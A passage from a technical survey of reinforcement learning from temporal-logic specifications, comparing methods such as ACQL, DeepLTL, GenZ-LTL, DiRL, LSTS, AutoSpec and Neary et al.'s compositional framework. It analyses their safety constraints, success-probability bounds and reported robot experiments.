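*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (ACQL; Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) learns safety separately. ACQL trains on one task at a time, so it doesn't reuse skills, but it shows how an avoidance clause can change from stage to stage. For each automaton state, it finds the transitions into states from which acceptance is impossible. The safety condition for that state is that none of these transitions occurs. If a task forbids blue only until the robot reaches a button, this condition no longer applies once the automaton moves to the next state.

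The agent measures safety with a number that is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't, such as its distance from the edge of a blue region. It learns one function that predicts the task reward and another that predicts the lowest safety number in the rest of the run. At each step, the agent considers only actions whose predicted lowest safety number is above zero and picks the one with the highest predicted reward.

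Predicting the lowest number is easier than predicting the total cost of all future violations, because only the sign of the lowest number matters. When Manganaris and colleagues used total cost instead, success on tasks with avoidance clauses fell from 75.4 to 4.6 per cent, even with the best of the four cost limits they tried.

GenZ-LTL uses a similar idea. Its safety signal is −1 at a safe step and 1 at a violation, and the agent learns to predict the signal's highest value over the rest of the run. Training requires this prediction to be at most zero and enforces this with a penalty on violations that varies with the robot's situation and adjusts during training. In use, GenZ-LTL considers safety when it picks a target, but unlike ACQL, it doesn't check each action separately.

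*One Subgoal at a Time* describes its avoidance sets as hard constraints, but ACQL applies its limit of zero to the average over runs, which makes the limit weak in a random environment. Suppose the lowest safety number is 1 in a safe run and −1 in a run with a violation. If the robot enters blue in 40 per cent of runs, the average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is still above the limit. The constraint therefore allows any violation probability below one half. Limiting violations to 1 per cent of runs would require an average of at least 0.98.

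The same calculation applies to GenZ-LTL, because it fits its prediction to observed outcomes by least squares, which estimates an average. In a deterministic environment with a fixed policy, the average is 1 or −1, and a limit of zero separates safe from unsafe behaviour perfectly. Violation rates in the experiments were far below one half, but the constraint doesn't guarantee this.

### What the theorems cover

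Jackermeier and Abate prove a bound on satisfaction probability that holds in random environments. It concerns a policy that maximises a special reward, which pays out at each visit to an accepting state and applies the discount only at those visits, not at the steps between them. Averaged over a distribution of formulas, the satisfaction probability of this policy is below the best achievable by at most

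2 · log(1/γ) · O

where O is the largest average number of accepting visits that any policy makes in runs that fail. If γ is 0.99 and O is 5, the bound is about 0.10, so the policy is within 10 percentage points of the best. But if the robot patrols an arena and usually completes 100 laps before slipping into blue, with one accepting visit per lap, O is at least 100 and the bound is about 2. Since no two probabilities differ by more than 1, the bound then says nothing.

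The experiments use ordinary discounting instead of this reward, because Jackermeier and Abate also want the agent to finish quickly. They acknowledge that the resulting policy may not have the highest satisfaction probability. In an example they adapt from earlier work, a safe action leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step and never fails. A risky action leads to a loop that visits an accepting state at every step but fails 1 per cent of the time at the start. Under ordinary discounting, the risky action has the higher value for every γ above about 0.01, and as γ approaches 1, its value grows to almost twice that of the safe action. Raising γ was enough to make the agent choose the safe route in the earlier example with two routes, but in this endless task it strengthens the agent's preference for the risky action.

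Manganaris and colleagues prove that ACQL's two functions converge to their optimal values if there are finitely many states and actions and the learning rates shrink at suitably different speeds. They conclude that the final policy never breaks the constraint, provided such a policy exists. This follows in a deterministic environment, but in a random one the limit of zero still permits some violations. The proof also doesn't cover their experiments, which use neural networks and continuous states.

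*One Subgoal at a Time* contains no theorem about satisfaction probability. Its case for GenZ-LTL rests on measurements.

### Measured success and violations

For each test, the table gives the success rate and then the violation rate, as percentages averaged over the formulas. The remaining runs ended without completing the task. LetterWorld is a 7 × 7 grid with 12 letters, each in two random cells. ZoneEnv has randomly placed zones in four colours. FlatWorld is a plane with fixed zones, where several propositions can be true at once.

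| Environment and formulas | Who ran all the methods | Runs per formula | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, 5 formulas | Jackermeier and Abate | 2,500 | 62 / not given | 99 / not given | – |
| ZoneEnv, 6 formulas | Jackermeier and Abate | 2,500 | 62 / not given | 93 / not given | – |
| FlatWorld, 5 formulas | Jackermeier and Abate | 2,500 | 59 / not given | 97 / not given | – |
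| LetterWorld, 4 of the same formulas | *One Subgoal at a Time* | 500 | 62 / 7 | 87 / under 1 | 98 / 0 |
| LetterWorld, 4 longer formulas | *One Subgoal at a Time* | 500 | 24 / 20 | 76 / 1 | 95 / 0 |
| ZoneEnv, 4 of the same formulas | *One Subgoal at a Time* | 500 | 57 / 17 | 91 / 4 | 99 / 1 |
| ZoneEnv, 4 longer formulas | *One Subgoal at a Time* | 500 | 16 / 13 | 87 / 3 | 98 / under 1 |
| ZoneEnv, 3 endless tasks | *One Subgoal at a Time* | 500 | – | – / 30 | – / 4 |

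In each test, the researchers who proposed the newest method also ran the older methods, and each set of runs used five trained agents. The statistical reliability of such rates is a separate question.

The two sets of DeepLTL results agree in ZoneEnv, where the success rates for the four shared formulas differ by at most 2 percentage points. They disagree in LetterWorld, where Jackermeier and Abate measured an average of 99 per cent on the four shared formulas and the later researchers measured 87 per cent. The most likely reason is that Jackermeier and Abate let the agent choose actions at random according to its policy's probabilities, while the later researchers had it act deterministically.

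LetterWorld's moves always have their intended effect, so a deterministic agent can get stuck in a loop, like the robot in the corridor example. Random choices break such loops but can also take the agent into a forbidden cell. When the later researchers let DeepLTL act randomly in LetterWorld, both its success rate and its violation rate rose, so reporting only the success rate would have made the change look like a pure improvement.

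The endless tasks are the closest test of a clause like G ¬blue. One of them required the agent to keep visiting blue and green zones and never enter a yellow or magenta one. Runs lasted 10,000 steps, ten times as long as in training. DeepLTL broke the avoidance clause in 39 per cent of runs and GenZ-LTL in 7 per cent. If the risk per step is constant, GenZ-LTL would break the clause in about half of runs of 100,000 steps.

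GenZ-LTL also did better than DeepLTL with a robot that is harder to control. The researchers replaced the simple robot in ZoneEnv with a simulated four-legged one and retested both methods on the four shared formulas. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 95 per cent of runs and violated the task in 4 per cent, while DeepLTL succeeded in 9 per cent and violated it in 23 per cent. A fall ends the episode, and the researchers think that DeepLTL's simple penalty for falling made it harder to learn to walk. They kept the networks and training settings the same, so DeepLTL might do better with settings that suit this robot.

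The researchers also tested the effects of GenZ-LTL's two main ideas separately, with a forbidden zone directly between the robot and its target. Treating avoidance as a constraint made the agent safer than DeepLTL even without merging the sensor readings. Merging them improved the results further.

Manganaris and colleagues compared ACQL with two other methods on three simulated robots: a point, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot. Each result comes from five trained agents with 16 runs each. On a task with one goal and a region to avoid throughout, ACQL succeeded in 100, 95 and 85 per cent of runs on the three robots. The Logical Options Framework, which learns a skill for each goal and penalises each unsafe step by 1,000, succeeded in 0, 15 and 9 per cent. CRM with reward shaping never exceeded 4 per cent. So even a large penalty was not enough to make the robots reach the goal safely,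 although the results don't separate safety violations from other failures.

An average can also hide large differences between trained agents. On a task that forbade a region only until the first goal, ACQL's point robot succeeded in 60 per cent of runs, with a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points across the five agents. These numbers are possible only if three agents succeeded in every run and two never did, so a user who trained a single agent could get one that always fails this task.

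Manganaris and colleagues also trained a policy to move a robot arm to three places in turn without touching the wall or table of a cabinet. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, and they then used it on a real arm in a real cabinet. The simulated cabinet matched the real one exactly, and the paper gives no success rate for the real arm.

### How arbitrary the test formulas were

DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL accept any LTL formula whose automaton is small enough to build, and neither needs formulas in training. Both papers claim that their methods can carry out arbitrary LTL tasks, but the experiments cover a few dozen fixed formulas and some random ones with a simple structure, all in navigation environments with correct labels. Except in the test of unreachable targets, the main GenZ-LTL experiments also used only tasks that the agent could complete.

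Formulas vary more than the stages that make them up. If the zones in ZoneEnv don't overlap, each stage requires reaching one of four colours and avoiding any combination of the other three. That gives 4 × 8, or 32, stages, leaving aside tasks that require the robot to stay in one place. Training can cover all of them. A new formula then puts familiar stages in a new order, which explains why a method that handles one stage at a time works well on long formulas. In LetterWorld, the same calculation gives 12 × 2¹¹, or 24,576, stages, but grouping the map's cells into those to reach, those to avoid and the rest makes many stages look alike.

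Sequences longer than those seen in training still test a policy that reads the whole plan. Jackermeier and Abate trained DeepLTL in LetterWorld on sequences of at most three stages, then tested it on sequences of six, each with a letter to avoid. It succeeded in 95 per cent of runs, compared with 62 per cent for GCRL-LTL and 13 per cent for LTL2Action.

The size of a formula was a poor guide to its difficulty. DeepLTL succeeded in 98 per cent of runs on a LetterWorld formula with 11 letters and an automaton of 656 states. It succeeded in only 82 per cent on a much shorter formula with a tiny automaton, in which the agent had to reach f and then g, avoiding five other letters until it reached f. Those five letters occupy 10 of the 49 cells, so almost all of the difficulty is in finding a path around them.

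## Planning a sequence of skills by their success probabilities

DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL use learned value estimates to choose what to do next, and neither bounds how often the agent fails if those estimates are wrong. Another approach is to train a separate skill for each step of each possible route, count how often each skill succeeds, and take the route whose success rates have the highest product. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) calls its version DiRL and proves that this product is a lower bound on the satisfaction probability, without assuming perfect skills or a deterministic environment.

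### The SPECTRL language

DiRL takes tasks written in SPECTRL, a specification language from 2019 with four constructs:

- achieve b: the run reaches a state where b is true.
- φ ensuring b: the run satisfies φ, and b is true at every step.
- φ₁; φ₂: the run satisfies φ₁ and then, starting from a later step, φ₂.
- φ₁ or φ₂: the run satisfies at least one of the two.

Here b is a condition on a single state, built from basic conditions with "and" and "or". There is no "not", so the designer has to supply "outside blue" as a basic condition. The running example becomes

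(achieve button; achieve cylinder) ensuring outside-blue

A run satisfies a SPECTRL formula as soon as one of its finite prefixes does, so SPECTRL tasks are co-safe. SPECTRL can't express an endless patrol, but researchers use it for long tasks that end, as in *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications* (2026).

### From formula to abstract graph

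DiRL translates the formula into an abstract graph. Each vertex is a region of states that counts as a subgoal, and each edge is a reach-avoid task: get from one region to the next without leaving the safe states. The translation builds the graph from the inside of the formula outwards:

- "Achieve b" gives a start vertex, a vertex for the states where b is true, and an edge between them.
- "Ensuring b" keeps the same graph but removes from every subgoal region the states where b is false, and requires b to stay true along every edge.
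- A sequence connects the end of the first graph to the subgoals that come first in the second.
- "Or" merges the start vertices of the two graphs.

For the running example, this gives a chain of three vertices: the start, the buttons outside blue, and the cylinders outside blue. Both edges require the robot to stay out of blue. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a run satisfies the formula exactly when it follows some path through the graph to a final vertex. The graph has at most one more vertex than the formula has constructs, so it can't become far larger than the formula, as automata for general temporal logic can.

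Their main example has nine rooms arranged in a square. The robot starts in the bottom-left room and must go to either the top-left or the bottom-right room, and then to the top-right room. Throughout, it must avoid an obstacle on the way to the top-left room. The graph has four vertices and four edges, and it comes from the formula alone, so it doesn't show that walls block the direct way from the bottom-right room to the top-right one.

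### Searching and training at the same time

DiRL trains a skill, or edge policy, for an edge and measures its success probability P. It gives the edge a weight of −log P, which is 0 for a skill that always succeeds and higher for less reliable skills. Because the sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, the path with the lowest total weight has the highest product of success probabilities.

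Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, repeatedly picks the nearest vertex it hasn't processed yet and looks at the edges leaving it. DiRL trains the skills for those edges only at that point. Here is how the search might go in the nine rooms, with invented success rates:

1. DiRL trains the two skills that leave the start. The one for the bottom-right room succeeds 99 per cent of the time, at a cost of 0.01. The one for the top-left room has to get around the obstacle and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, at a cost of 0.11.
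2. The bottom-right room is nearer, so DiRL trains a skill to go from there to the top-right room. Because of the walls, it succeeds only 5 per cent of the time. The route as a whole has a product of about 0.05 and a cost of about 3.
3. The top-left room is now the nearest unprocessed vertex. DiRL trains a skill to go from there to the top-right room, which succeeds 95 per cent of the time. This route has a product of 0.855 and a cost of 0.16.
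4. The top-right room is now nearest, and it is a final vertex. The search ends, and the robot takes the route through the top-left room.

An agent that took the easiest first step would have gone to the bottom-right room. The search can also avoid unnecessary training. Without the walls, the skill in step 2 might succeed 95 per cent of the time, for a total cost of 0.06. The top-right room would then be nearer than the top-left one, and the search would end without training the skill in step 3.

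Each skill also needs start states for training. DiRL runs the skills it has already trained along the best path to a region, records the states in which successful runs reach that region, and trains the next skill from those states. Every skill on the path that DiRL finally returns therefore starts from the same distribution of states in use as in training.

### Why the product is a lower bound

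Take a path with k skills. Let p₁ be the probability that the first skill safely reaches its region from the task's starting states. Let p₂ be the probability that the second skill safely reaches its region from the states where successful runs of the first skill end, and so on up to pₖ. The proof of Jothimurugan and colleagues, which they call Theorem 4.2, comes down to four steps:

1. If every skill succeeds in turn, the run follows a path through the graph to a final vertex, so it satisfies the formula. The satisfaction probability is therefore at least the probability that every skill succeeds.
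2. The probability that every skill succeeds is the probability that the first succeeds, times the probability that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on.
3. In an MDP, what happens after the first skill ends depends only on the state where it ends. The probability that the second skill succeeds given that the first did is therefore exactly p₂, because p₂ is defined for those states. The same argument applies to each later skill.
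4. The satisfaction probability is therefore at least p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ, which is e to the power of minus the path's total cost.

The result is a lower bound because the robot can also succeed by accident. For example, it might miss the top-left room but wander through the bottom-right room to the top-right one.

None of the steps requires the skills to be optimal or the actions to be deterministic. The main theorem on skill machines applies to a robot with exact value functions, whereas DiRL's bound uses the success probabilities of the skills the robot actually has, which already account for their mistakes and any wheel slips. A badly trained skill therefore lowers the bound without making it false, as does a skill that takes a risky gap because its training discounted later rewards. If the robot gets through the gap 80 per cent of the time, the edge has a probability of 0.8, and the search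 can compare that edge with others but can't make the skill take the detour.

The proof doesn't assume that successes are independent either. Suppose the floor is slippery on half of all days, and two skills each always succeed on a dry floor and succeed half the time on a slippery one. The probability that both succeed is 0.625. Multiplying their separate success rates of 0.75 gives only about 0.56, because it ignores that a success by the first skill is evidence that the floor is dry. DiRL's definition accounts for this. Two thirds of the first skill's successes happen on a dry floor, so p₂ is 5/6, and 0.75 × 5/6 is 0.625.

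### What the product requires of each skill

Reliability falls quickly as sequences get longer.

| Skills in sequence | Product if each succeeds 95% of the time | Success needed from each for a product of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 97.5% |
| 5 | 0.77 | 99.0% |
| 10 | 0.60 | 99.5% |
| 25 | 0.28 | 99.8% |

When skills rarely fail, the failure rate of a sequence is approximately the sum of the skills' failure rates. A sequence of five skills that each fail 1 per cent of the time fails at most 5 per cent of the time, so a designer can divide the acceptable failure rate for the sequence among its skills.

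Improving the weakest skill usually helps the most. If one skill succeeds 80 per cent of the time and four others 99 per cent, the product of their success probabilities is 0.77. Making the four good skills perfect raises the product only to 0.80, while bringing the weak one up to 99 per cent raises it to 0.95.

A longer plan can also be more likely to succeed. In the earlier choice between going to a charging dock and going to a button and then a cylinder, suppose the skill for the dock works half the time and the other two skills each work 95 per cent of the time. The longer plan's success probabilities multiply to 0.90, giving a cost of 0.10, while the dock has a probability of 0.50 and a cost of 0.69. DiRL therefore chooses the longer plan, whereas a skill machine would choose the dock.

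### The 2021 experiments

Jothimurugan and colleagues tested DiRL on simulated rooms and a simulated robot arm. The hardest room task had 16 rooms and required four journeys in a row, each to a diagonally opposite room through either of the other two corners, so the robot needed eight skills in sequence. On average over ten training runs, DiRL learned good policies for this task and four shorter ones. The number of training steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges in the graph. None of the comparison methods, including HRM and Q-learning on a reward machine, could handle more than one journey. Some of this advantage may arise because DiRL could start training in the middle of a task, while the other methods had to get there from the beginning.

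The nine-room tests included the task with the misleading first step. DiRL learned to solve it, and the other methods didn't.

The robot arm, from the Fetch benchmark, had to approach a block, grip it, lift it and move it to a target. In the hardest of the task's three versions, it also had to choose between two pairs of targets. Over five training runs, DiRL again learned all three versions, while the other methods were ineffective.

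These experiments tested planning more thoroughly than they tested the theorem's two main strengths. In the room environments, every move has its intended effect and only the starting position is random, so these tasks provide little evidence about random transitions. None of the arm tasks had an avoidance clause. The room tasks did, but the published curves show only the overall success probability, so they don't separate collisions with obstacles from runs that never arrived.

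### Limits of the search and the bound

The theorem applies to true probabilities, but DiRL only estimates them from sample runs, so the product of its estimates is not a proven bound. Other researchers have since proved lower bounds for individual edges.

The search may also miss the best path. Dijkstra's algorithm guarantees the shortest path only if each edge has a fixed weight, but here an edge's weight depends on how the robot arrived. Suppose one route reaches a room 95 per cent of the time but leaves the robot in a corner, where the next skill works half the time. Another route reaches the same room 90 per cent of the time and leaves the robot by the door, where the next skill works 99 per cent of the time. DiRL keeps the first route because it is more likely to reach the room, so the robot completes both steps about 48 per cent of the time instead of 89 per cent. The bound of 48 per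 cent is still correct for the chosen route. Jothimurugan and colleagues acknowledge that the weights aren't fixed and call the search an effective heuristic.

DiRL also commits to the same path for every run. For example, suppose a wall divides the starting area and the robot is equally likely to begin on either side. It can reach only the button from the left side and only the cylinder from the right, and reaching either completes the task. DiRL picks one target in advance, so it succeeds half the time, while a robot that chose its target after seeing which side it was on could always succeed.

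Finally, training requires the ability to restart from any state the robot has visited. This is easy in a simulator but usually not on a physical robot. The researchers suggest running the earlier skills again to get back to the right region and starting over whenever one fails. That works, but every training episode for a late skill then includes running all the skills before it.

### Skills that start somewhere new

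In DiRL, a skill's success probability depends on the distribution of states it starts from. Suppose the skill for reaching a cylinder succeeds 95 per cent of the time when the robot starts to the right of a button, and 60 per cent when it starts to the left. If the previous skill always arrives on the right, the measured probability is 0.95. In a new task, the robot comes from the other direction and arrives on the left 80 per cent of the time. The skill hasn't changed, but its success probability falls to 0.67, so the old figure of 0.95 is no longer a valid bound.

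Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization*, aim to learn skills that work in any order. Their example is a small racing car that must drive any track made from five kinds of segment, such as a straight or a sharp right turn, with one skill for each kind. If each skill learns only to reach the end of its own segment, the car may enter the next segment in a position that the next skill wasn't trained on. Training the next skill from such positions can fix that. But the car may also finish a turn close to a wall and facing it, where even a well-trained skill would struggle. In that case, the earlier skill has to change so that it ends in a better position.

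They treat training as a game in which an opponent chooses the next segment each time the car finishes one. When a skill ends in state s, it receives the value of the worst possible next skill from there:

value at the end = min over next skills σ′ of V(s, σ′)

Suppose a fast exit from a turn is worth 10 before four of the five possible segments but only 2 before the fifth, a sharp left. A slower, centred exit is worth 7 whichever segment comes next. The fast exit has the higher average, 8.4 compared with 7, but the slow exit scores better in the game because its worst case is 7 instead of 2.

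The value the car can secure in this game is a lower bound on its expected discounted reward on the worst track. The game is at least as hard as any real track because the opponent sees where the car has ended up before choosing the next segment, while a real track's layout is fixed in advance. Jothimurugan and colleagues also prove that a form of Q-learning finds the optimal values when there are finitely many states and actions. Their experiments use a neural-network version, ROSAC, which has no such proof. Both results concern discounted reward, so neither bounds a satisfaction probability.

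They tested the method on up to 25 track segments in a row and, with a simpler robot, on up to five rooms in a row. ROSAC clearly outperformed skills trained separately. It also outperformed skills that trained on the states their predecessors reached but learned only to finish their own stage. In the rooms, such skills sometimes left through the left half of an exit, which made it hard to reach the right-hand exit of the next room.

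DiRL's edge policies have the same weakness, since each one trains on the right starting states but maximises only its own success. A bad hand-over lowers the next skill's success probability, so the bound accounts for it, but DiRL does nothing to prevent it. Training against the worst next skill makes bad hand-overs less likely, but ruling them out would require conditions that hold for every state where a skill can end.

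### Spending less on training

DiRL gives every edge the same preset amount of training, even one that leads nowhere useful. *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shukla, Wright and colleagues, 2024) introduces LSTS, which trains skills in short bursts and usually gives the next burst to the skill with the highest recent returns. Once a skill reliably reaches a region, LSTS drops all the edges that are useful only as other ways to get there. It reaches each starting region by running skills it has already learned, so it doesn't need resets to visited states.

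In a grid where the agent had to fetch one of two keys, open a door and reach a goal without touching lava, LSTS needed 2.7 million steps and succeeded in 96 per cent of runs. DiRL needed 5.5 million steps and succeeded in 94 per cent. A version of DiRL that stopped training each skill once it was good enough needed 4.1 million, so stopping early accounts for about half of LSTS's saving. Shukla and colleagues say LSTS needs orders of magnitude fewer steps than their baselines, including DiRL, but in this test it needed about half as many as DiRL.

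This saving reduces reliability because LSTS keeps the first route it learns, which may not be the one most likely to succeed. It may also drop a route that would have left the robot in a better position for the next skill.

Shukla and colleagues also state that the sequence satisfies the task with probability at least η, where η is the success threshold for each skill. Applying the threshold to each skill separately doesn't guarantee this. If three skills each succeed 95 per cent of the time from the states where the previous one ends, all three succeed only about 86 per cent of the time. The claim would be correct if the threshold applied to the whole run from the start of the task to the end of each skill.

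### When one step changes the next

Suppose the robot must visit a red ball and then a blue ball. The blue ball is behind a locked door, and the key is in the room where the robot starts. If the robot uses a skill trained only to reach the red ball, it leaves the key behind and has to come back for it later. Xu and Fekri (2024) use this example in *Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning* to argue that Dijkstra's algorithm and value iteration over subtasks fail when one subtask affects the reward of another.

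The graph loses information here because its vertex for the red ball doesn't record whether the robot has the key. Xu and Fekri replace the graph search with a neural network. It predicts the situation after each possible subtask, passes information back from later subtasks to earlier ones, and outputs the next subtask with an estimate of the return for the rest of the task. The policy that moves the robot also takes the remaining task as input, so it can learn to pick up the key on the way. Unlike DiRL, the trained system can attempt a new SPECTRL task without further training.

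It earned higher returns than an option-based method in most tests and learned faster than LTL2Action. The option-based method did best in one simple environment where the subtasks had little effect on each other. The comparison measured average return on randomly generated tasks, so it gives no satisfaction probabilities. The planner's estimates are learned predictions rather than measured success rates, and the product bound does not apply to them.

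### Changing the graph when a skill falls short

Sometimes no amount of training makes an edge reliable, because the designer drew a region too broadly. It might include a dead end, for example. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, which looks at the successes and failures of a weak skill and tries up to four repairs:

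- It shrinks the target to the part that successful runs reached, and adds places where runs failed to the forbidden states.
- It adds a waypoint halfway along successful runs, which splits a long skill into two shorter ones.
- It separates the good starting states from the bad ones and makes the good ones a new, smaller region for earlier skills to aim at.
- It looks for a detour through another region in the graph.

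Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the repaired specification also satisfies the original. A lower bound on the probability of satisfying the repaired specification therefore also holds for the original.

In a grid of 100 rooms with random walls and subgoals, DiRL alone reached about 20 per cent, and DiRL with AutoSpec reached about 60 per cent. Each figure is the product of the skills' success rates along the best path, each estimated from 1,000 runs, rather than the success rate of complete runs. A path in the fixed 100-room task has four edges, and a product of 0.6 over four edges corresponds to about 0.88 per skill, well below the target of 0.99 per skill. AutoSpec's repairs also need some successful runs to learn from. When LSTS supplied the skills for the fixed task, several edges never succeeded, and AutoSpec could not repair them.

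When tested as the only repair, separating good starting states from bad ones raised success from 40 to 80 per cent. Such a gain carries over to a whole task only if an earlier skill can bring the robot to the good states. If the robot's starting state is random, excluding the bad states raises the measured success rate, but the robot still fails as often as before.

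## Entry and exit conditions: when one skill may follow another

DiRL measures each skill from the states where the previous skill leaves the robot, so its figures no longer hold if a different skill comes first. An alternative is to fix in advance the set of states from which a skill may start, and require it to succeed with at least a given probability from each of them. That minimum then holds after any skill that ends inside the set. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis et al., 2021) developed this idea, and *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal et al., 2023) extended it to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

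### The specification of a skill

A skill in this framework has a policy, a set I of entry conditions, a set F of exit conditions and a time limit T. The skill may start only in a state in I, and it ends when the robot reaches a state in F or after T steps. Its specification requires the policy to reach F within T steps with probability at least p from every state in I.

In our example, the exit set of the button skill could contain the states where the robot is within half a metre of a button, outside any blue region, and moving at no more than half a metre per second. The speed limit is meant to exclude states where the robot is sliding towards a blue region too fast to stop. The main theorem on skill machines has to cover such states, but here the designer can leave them out of the entry sets.

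A collection of skills is composable if, for any two skills A and B, one of the following is true:

F_A ⊆ I_B or F_A ∩ I_B = ∅

For skills A and B to be composable, B must be able to start either everywhere A may end or nowhere A may end. Suppose the cylinder skill can start only to the right of a button, while the button skill may finish on either side. The cylinder skill can then start from some of the places where the button skill may end but not others, so the two are not composable. The designer could let the cylinder skill start on both sides, or require the button skill to finish on the right. Either change makes one of the skills harder to learn. The check requires only the sets of start and end conditions, so the designer can do it before any training.

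### The high-level model and Theorem 1

Neary and colleagues plan with a small MDP that they call the high-level model. Its states are a goal state, a failure state, and groups of environment states from which exactly the same skills may start. Its actions are the skills. Choosing skill c leads, with probability p_c, to the group that contains its exit set, and otherwise to the failure state. Composability ensures that the whole exit set lies in a single group.

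The framework handles tasks of the form "reach this target set". Temporal-logic tasks that a finite run can complete, including the running example, take this form in the product MDP. In the example, entering blue makes the target unreachable, so the success probability covers both reaching the target and avoiding blue. But the model uses the same failure state for running out of time and for entering blue, so a success probability of 0.95 still allows the robot to enter blue in 5 per cent of runs.

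Theorem 1 assumes that every skill meets its required probability from every one of its entry states. It then states that, for any plan, the real system reaches the target with at least the probability that the high-level model gives. The proof compares paths in the model with runs of the robot:

1. Take a path through the model that uses skill A and then skill B, with required probabilities of 0.98 and 0.97. The model gives it a probability of 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.951.
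2. The robot starts in A's entry set, so A succeeds with probability at least 0.98. It then ends in A's exit set, which lies inside B's entry set.
3. We don't know how often A ends in each of these states, but B succeeds with probability at least 0.97 from all of them. An average of numbers that are all at least 0.97 is also at least 0.97, so both skills succeed with probability at least 0.951.
4. The same argument works for longer paths. Different paths correspond to different runs, so adding up their probabilities gives the theorem.

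Like DiRL's bound, the theorem doesn't require optimal skills or deterministic transitions. It also doesn't require the robot to observe the full state, but Neary and colleagues assume that something, such as an external signal, ends the skill once the robot is in the exit set.

The bound is conservative because it treats every entry state as if it were the worst one. If 70 per cent of the time A leaves the robot in a position from which B succeeds with probability 0.99, the true probability of completing the whole path is at least 0.964, higher than the bound of 0.951.

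The model also treats every failure as final. This matches the system in the two papers, which stops when a skill runs out of time, but a robot that can try again may succeed more often. If a skill succeeds 90 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves the robot unharmed in one of the skill's entry states, allowing a second attempt raises the chance of success to 99 per cent, but the model still uses 90 per cent.

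### Splitting a target among the skills

A designer usually starts with a target for the whole task, such as 0.95, and needs to know how reliable each skill has to be. Neary and colleagues find the requirements by solving an optimisation problem. Its variables are the required probabilities p_c and the numbers x(s, c), where x(s, c) is the expected number of times that the robot starts skill c in high-level state s. The problem is to minimise the sum of all the p_c under two conditions:

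- In every state except the goal and failure states, the expected number of skills started equals the expected number of arrivals, counting the start of the task as one arrival. Each skill c started in state s contributes x(s, c) · p_c arrivals at the next state.
- The expected number of arrivals at the goal is at least 0.95.

The solution also gives the plan, because x shows how often to choose each skill in each state.

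Suppose a small labyrinth has two routes to the goal. The short one uses skill A to reach a hall and skill B to cross a room with lava. The long one uses skills C, D and E to go around the lava. On the short route, the robot starts A once and starts B with probability p_A, so the second condition becomes p_A × p_B ≥ 0.95. The sum p_A + p_B is smallest when both equal √0.95, about 0.975. On the long route, each skill would need the cube root of 0.95, about 0.983, and the sum would be larger. The solution therefore uses the short route and requires nothing of C, D or E. This choice depends only on the number of skills, because nobody has yet measured how hard the lava room is.

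The algorithm then trains the skill furthest below its requirement, estimates that skill's success probability, and solves the problem again. A skill's requirement cannot fall below the success probability it already achieves, and once the skill has used up its training budget, the requirement cannot rise above that probability either. Suppose A reaches 0.98 but B is stuck at 0.88.

| Skill | Route | First requirement | Estimate after training | New requirement |
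|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Short | 0.975 | 0.98 | 0.98, no longer used |
| B | Short | 0.975 | 0.88, budget used up | 0.88, no longer used |
| C | Long | 0 | Not trained | 0.983 |
| D | Long | 0 | Not trained | 0.983 |
| E | Long | 0 | Not trained | 0.983 |

The short route can now succeed at most 88 per cent of the time, even with a perfect A, so the plan switches to the long one. If C then reaches 0.99 and D reaches 0.995, the requirement for E falls to about 0.964. The algorithm stops when the success probability computed from the model is at least 0.95 or when no requirements can meet the target. In the second case, the designer can lower the target, allow more training or divide the task into smaller skills.

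### Worst case and average

Theorem 1 needs a lower bound on success probability that holds for every entry state, and this can be far below the average. A skill that always succeeds from 99 per cent of its entry states and always fails from the rest has an average success probability of 0.99, but its worst case is 0, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a plan that depends on it.

Using the average instead of the worst case can be badly wrong. If the second skill fails from states where the robot faces a wall, and the previous skill always leaves it facing a wall, the second skill fails every time. DiRL's bound also avoids this error and is tighter than a worst-case bound, but it holds for only one sequence rather than every composable sequence.

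*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) averages over the ways an agent can enter a room, weighting each by its estimated likelihood when a random planner chooses the route. Because this average doesn't depend on one fixed sequence, the guarantees for each room can be reused. However, a planner that often enters a room in ways that are rare under the random planner could do worse than the average suggests.

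If the designer knows which entry states are bad, removing them from the skill's allowed entry states raises its worst-case success probability from 0 to 1. Every earlier skill must then finish outside those states, which may lower its own success probability.

Finding the bad states is harder. In a grid, one can test every entry state, but a continuous space has infinitely many. Neary and colleagues define the requirement as a worst case but estimate it from 300 runs from random entry states. In the example above, about three of the 300 runs would fail, and the estimate would be 0.99. If only 1 in 10,000 entry states were bad, 300 runs would show no failures 97 per cent of the time. The researchers acknowledge that random sampling estimates the lower bound only roughly, particularly in continuous spaces.

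The 2021 paper suggests using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, to get a range for the worst case. However, when runs start from random entry states, the inequality bounds only the average. In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, Klukas and Neary (2026) note that certifying the worst case also requires bounds that hold across the whole entry set.

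### The labyrinth experiments

Neary and colleagues tested the method in a labyrinth with 12 skills, most of which cross a single room. The task was to reach the goal without touching lava, with probability at least 0.95. In the first version, a grid with 1,600 states, each action had a 10 per cent chance of producing the effect of a different action.

The algorithm first chose the shortest route, which used four skills and went through the lava rooms. The skill for the upper lava room needed a success rate of about 0.97 but reached only 0.88 after its full budget of 500,000 training steps. The algorithm switched to a route that avoids the lava and uses five other skills. Dividing the overall target of 0.95 equally meant that each skill needed a success rate of 0.99, since 0.99⁵ is about 0.95. All five met this requirement, and the system's success rate rose above 0.95. All ten training runs,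 each with a different random seed, met the target within 1.4 million steps.

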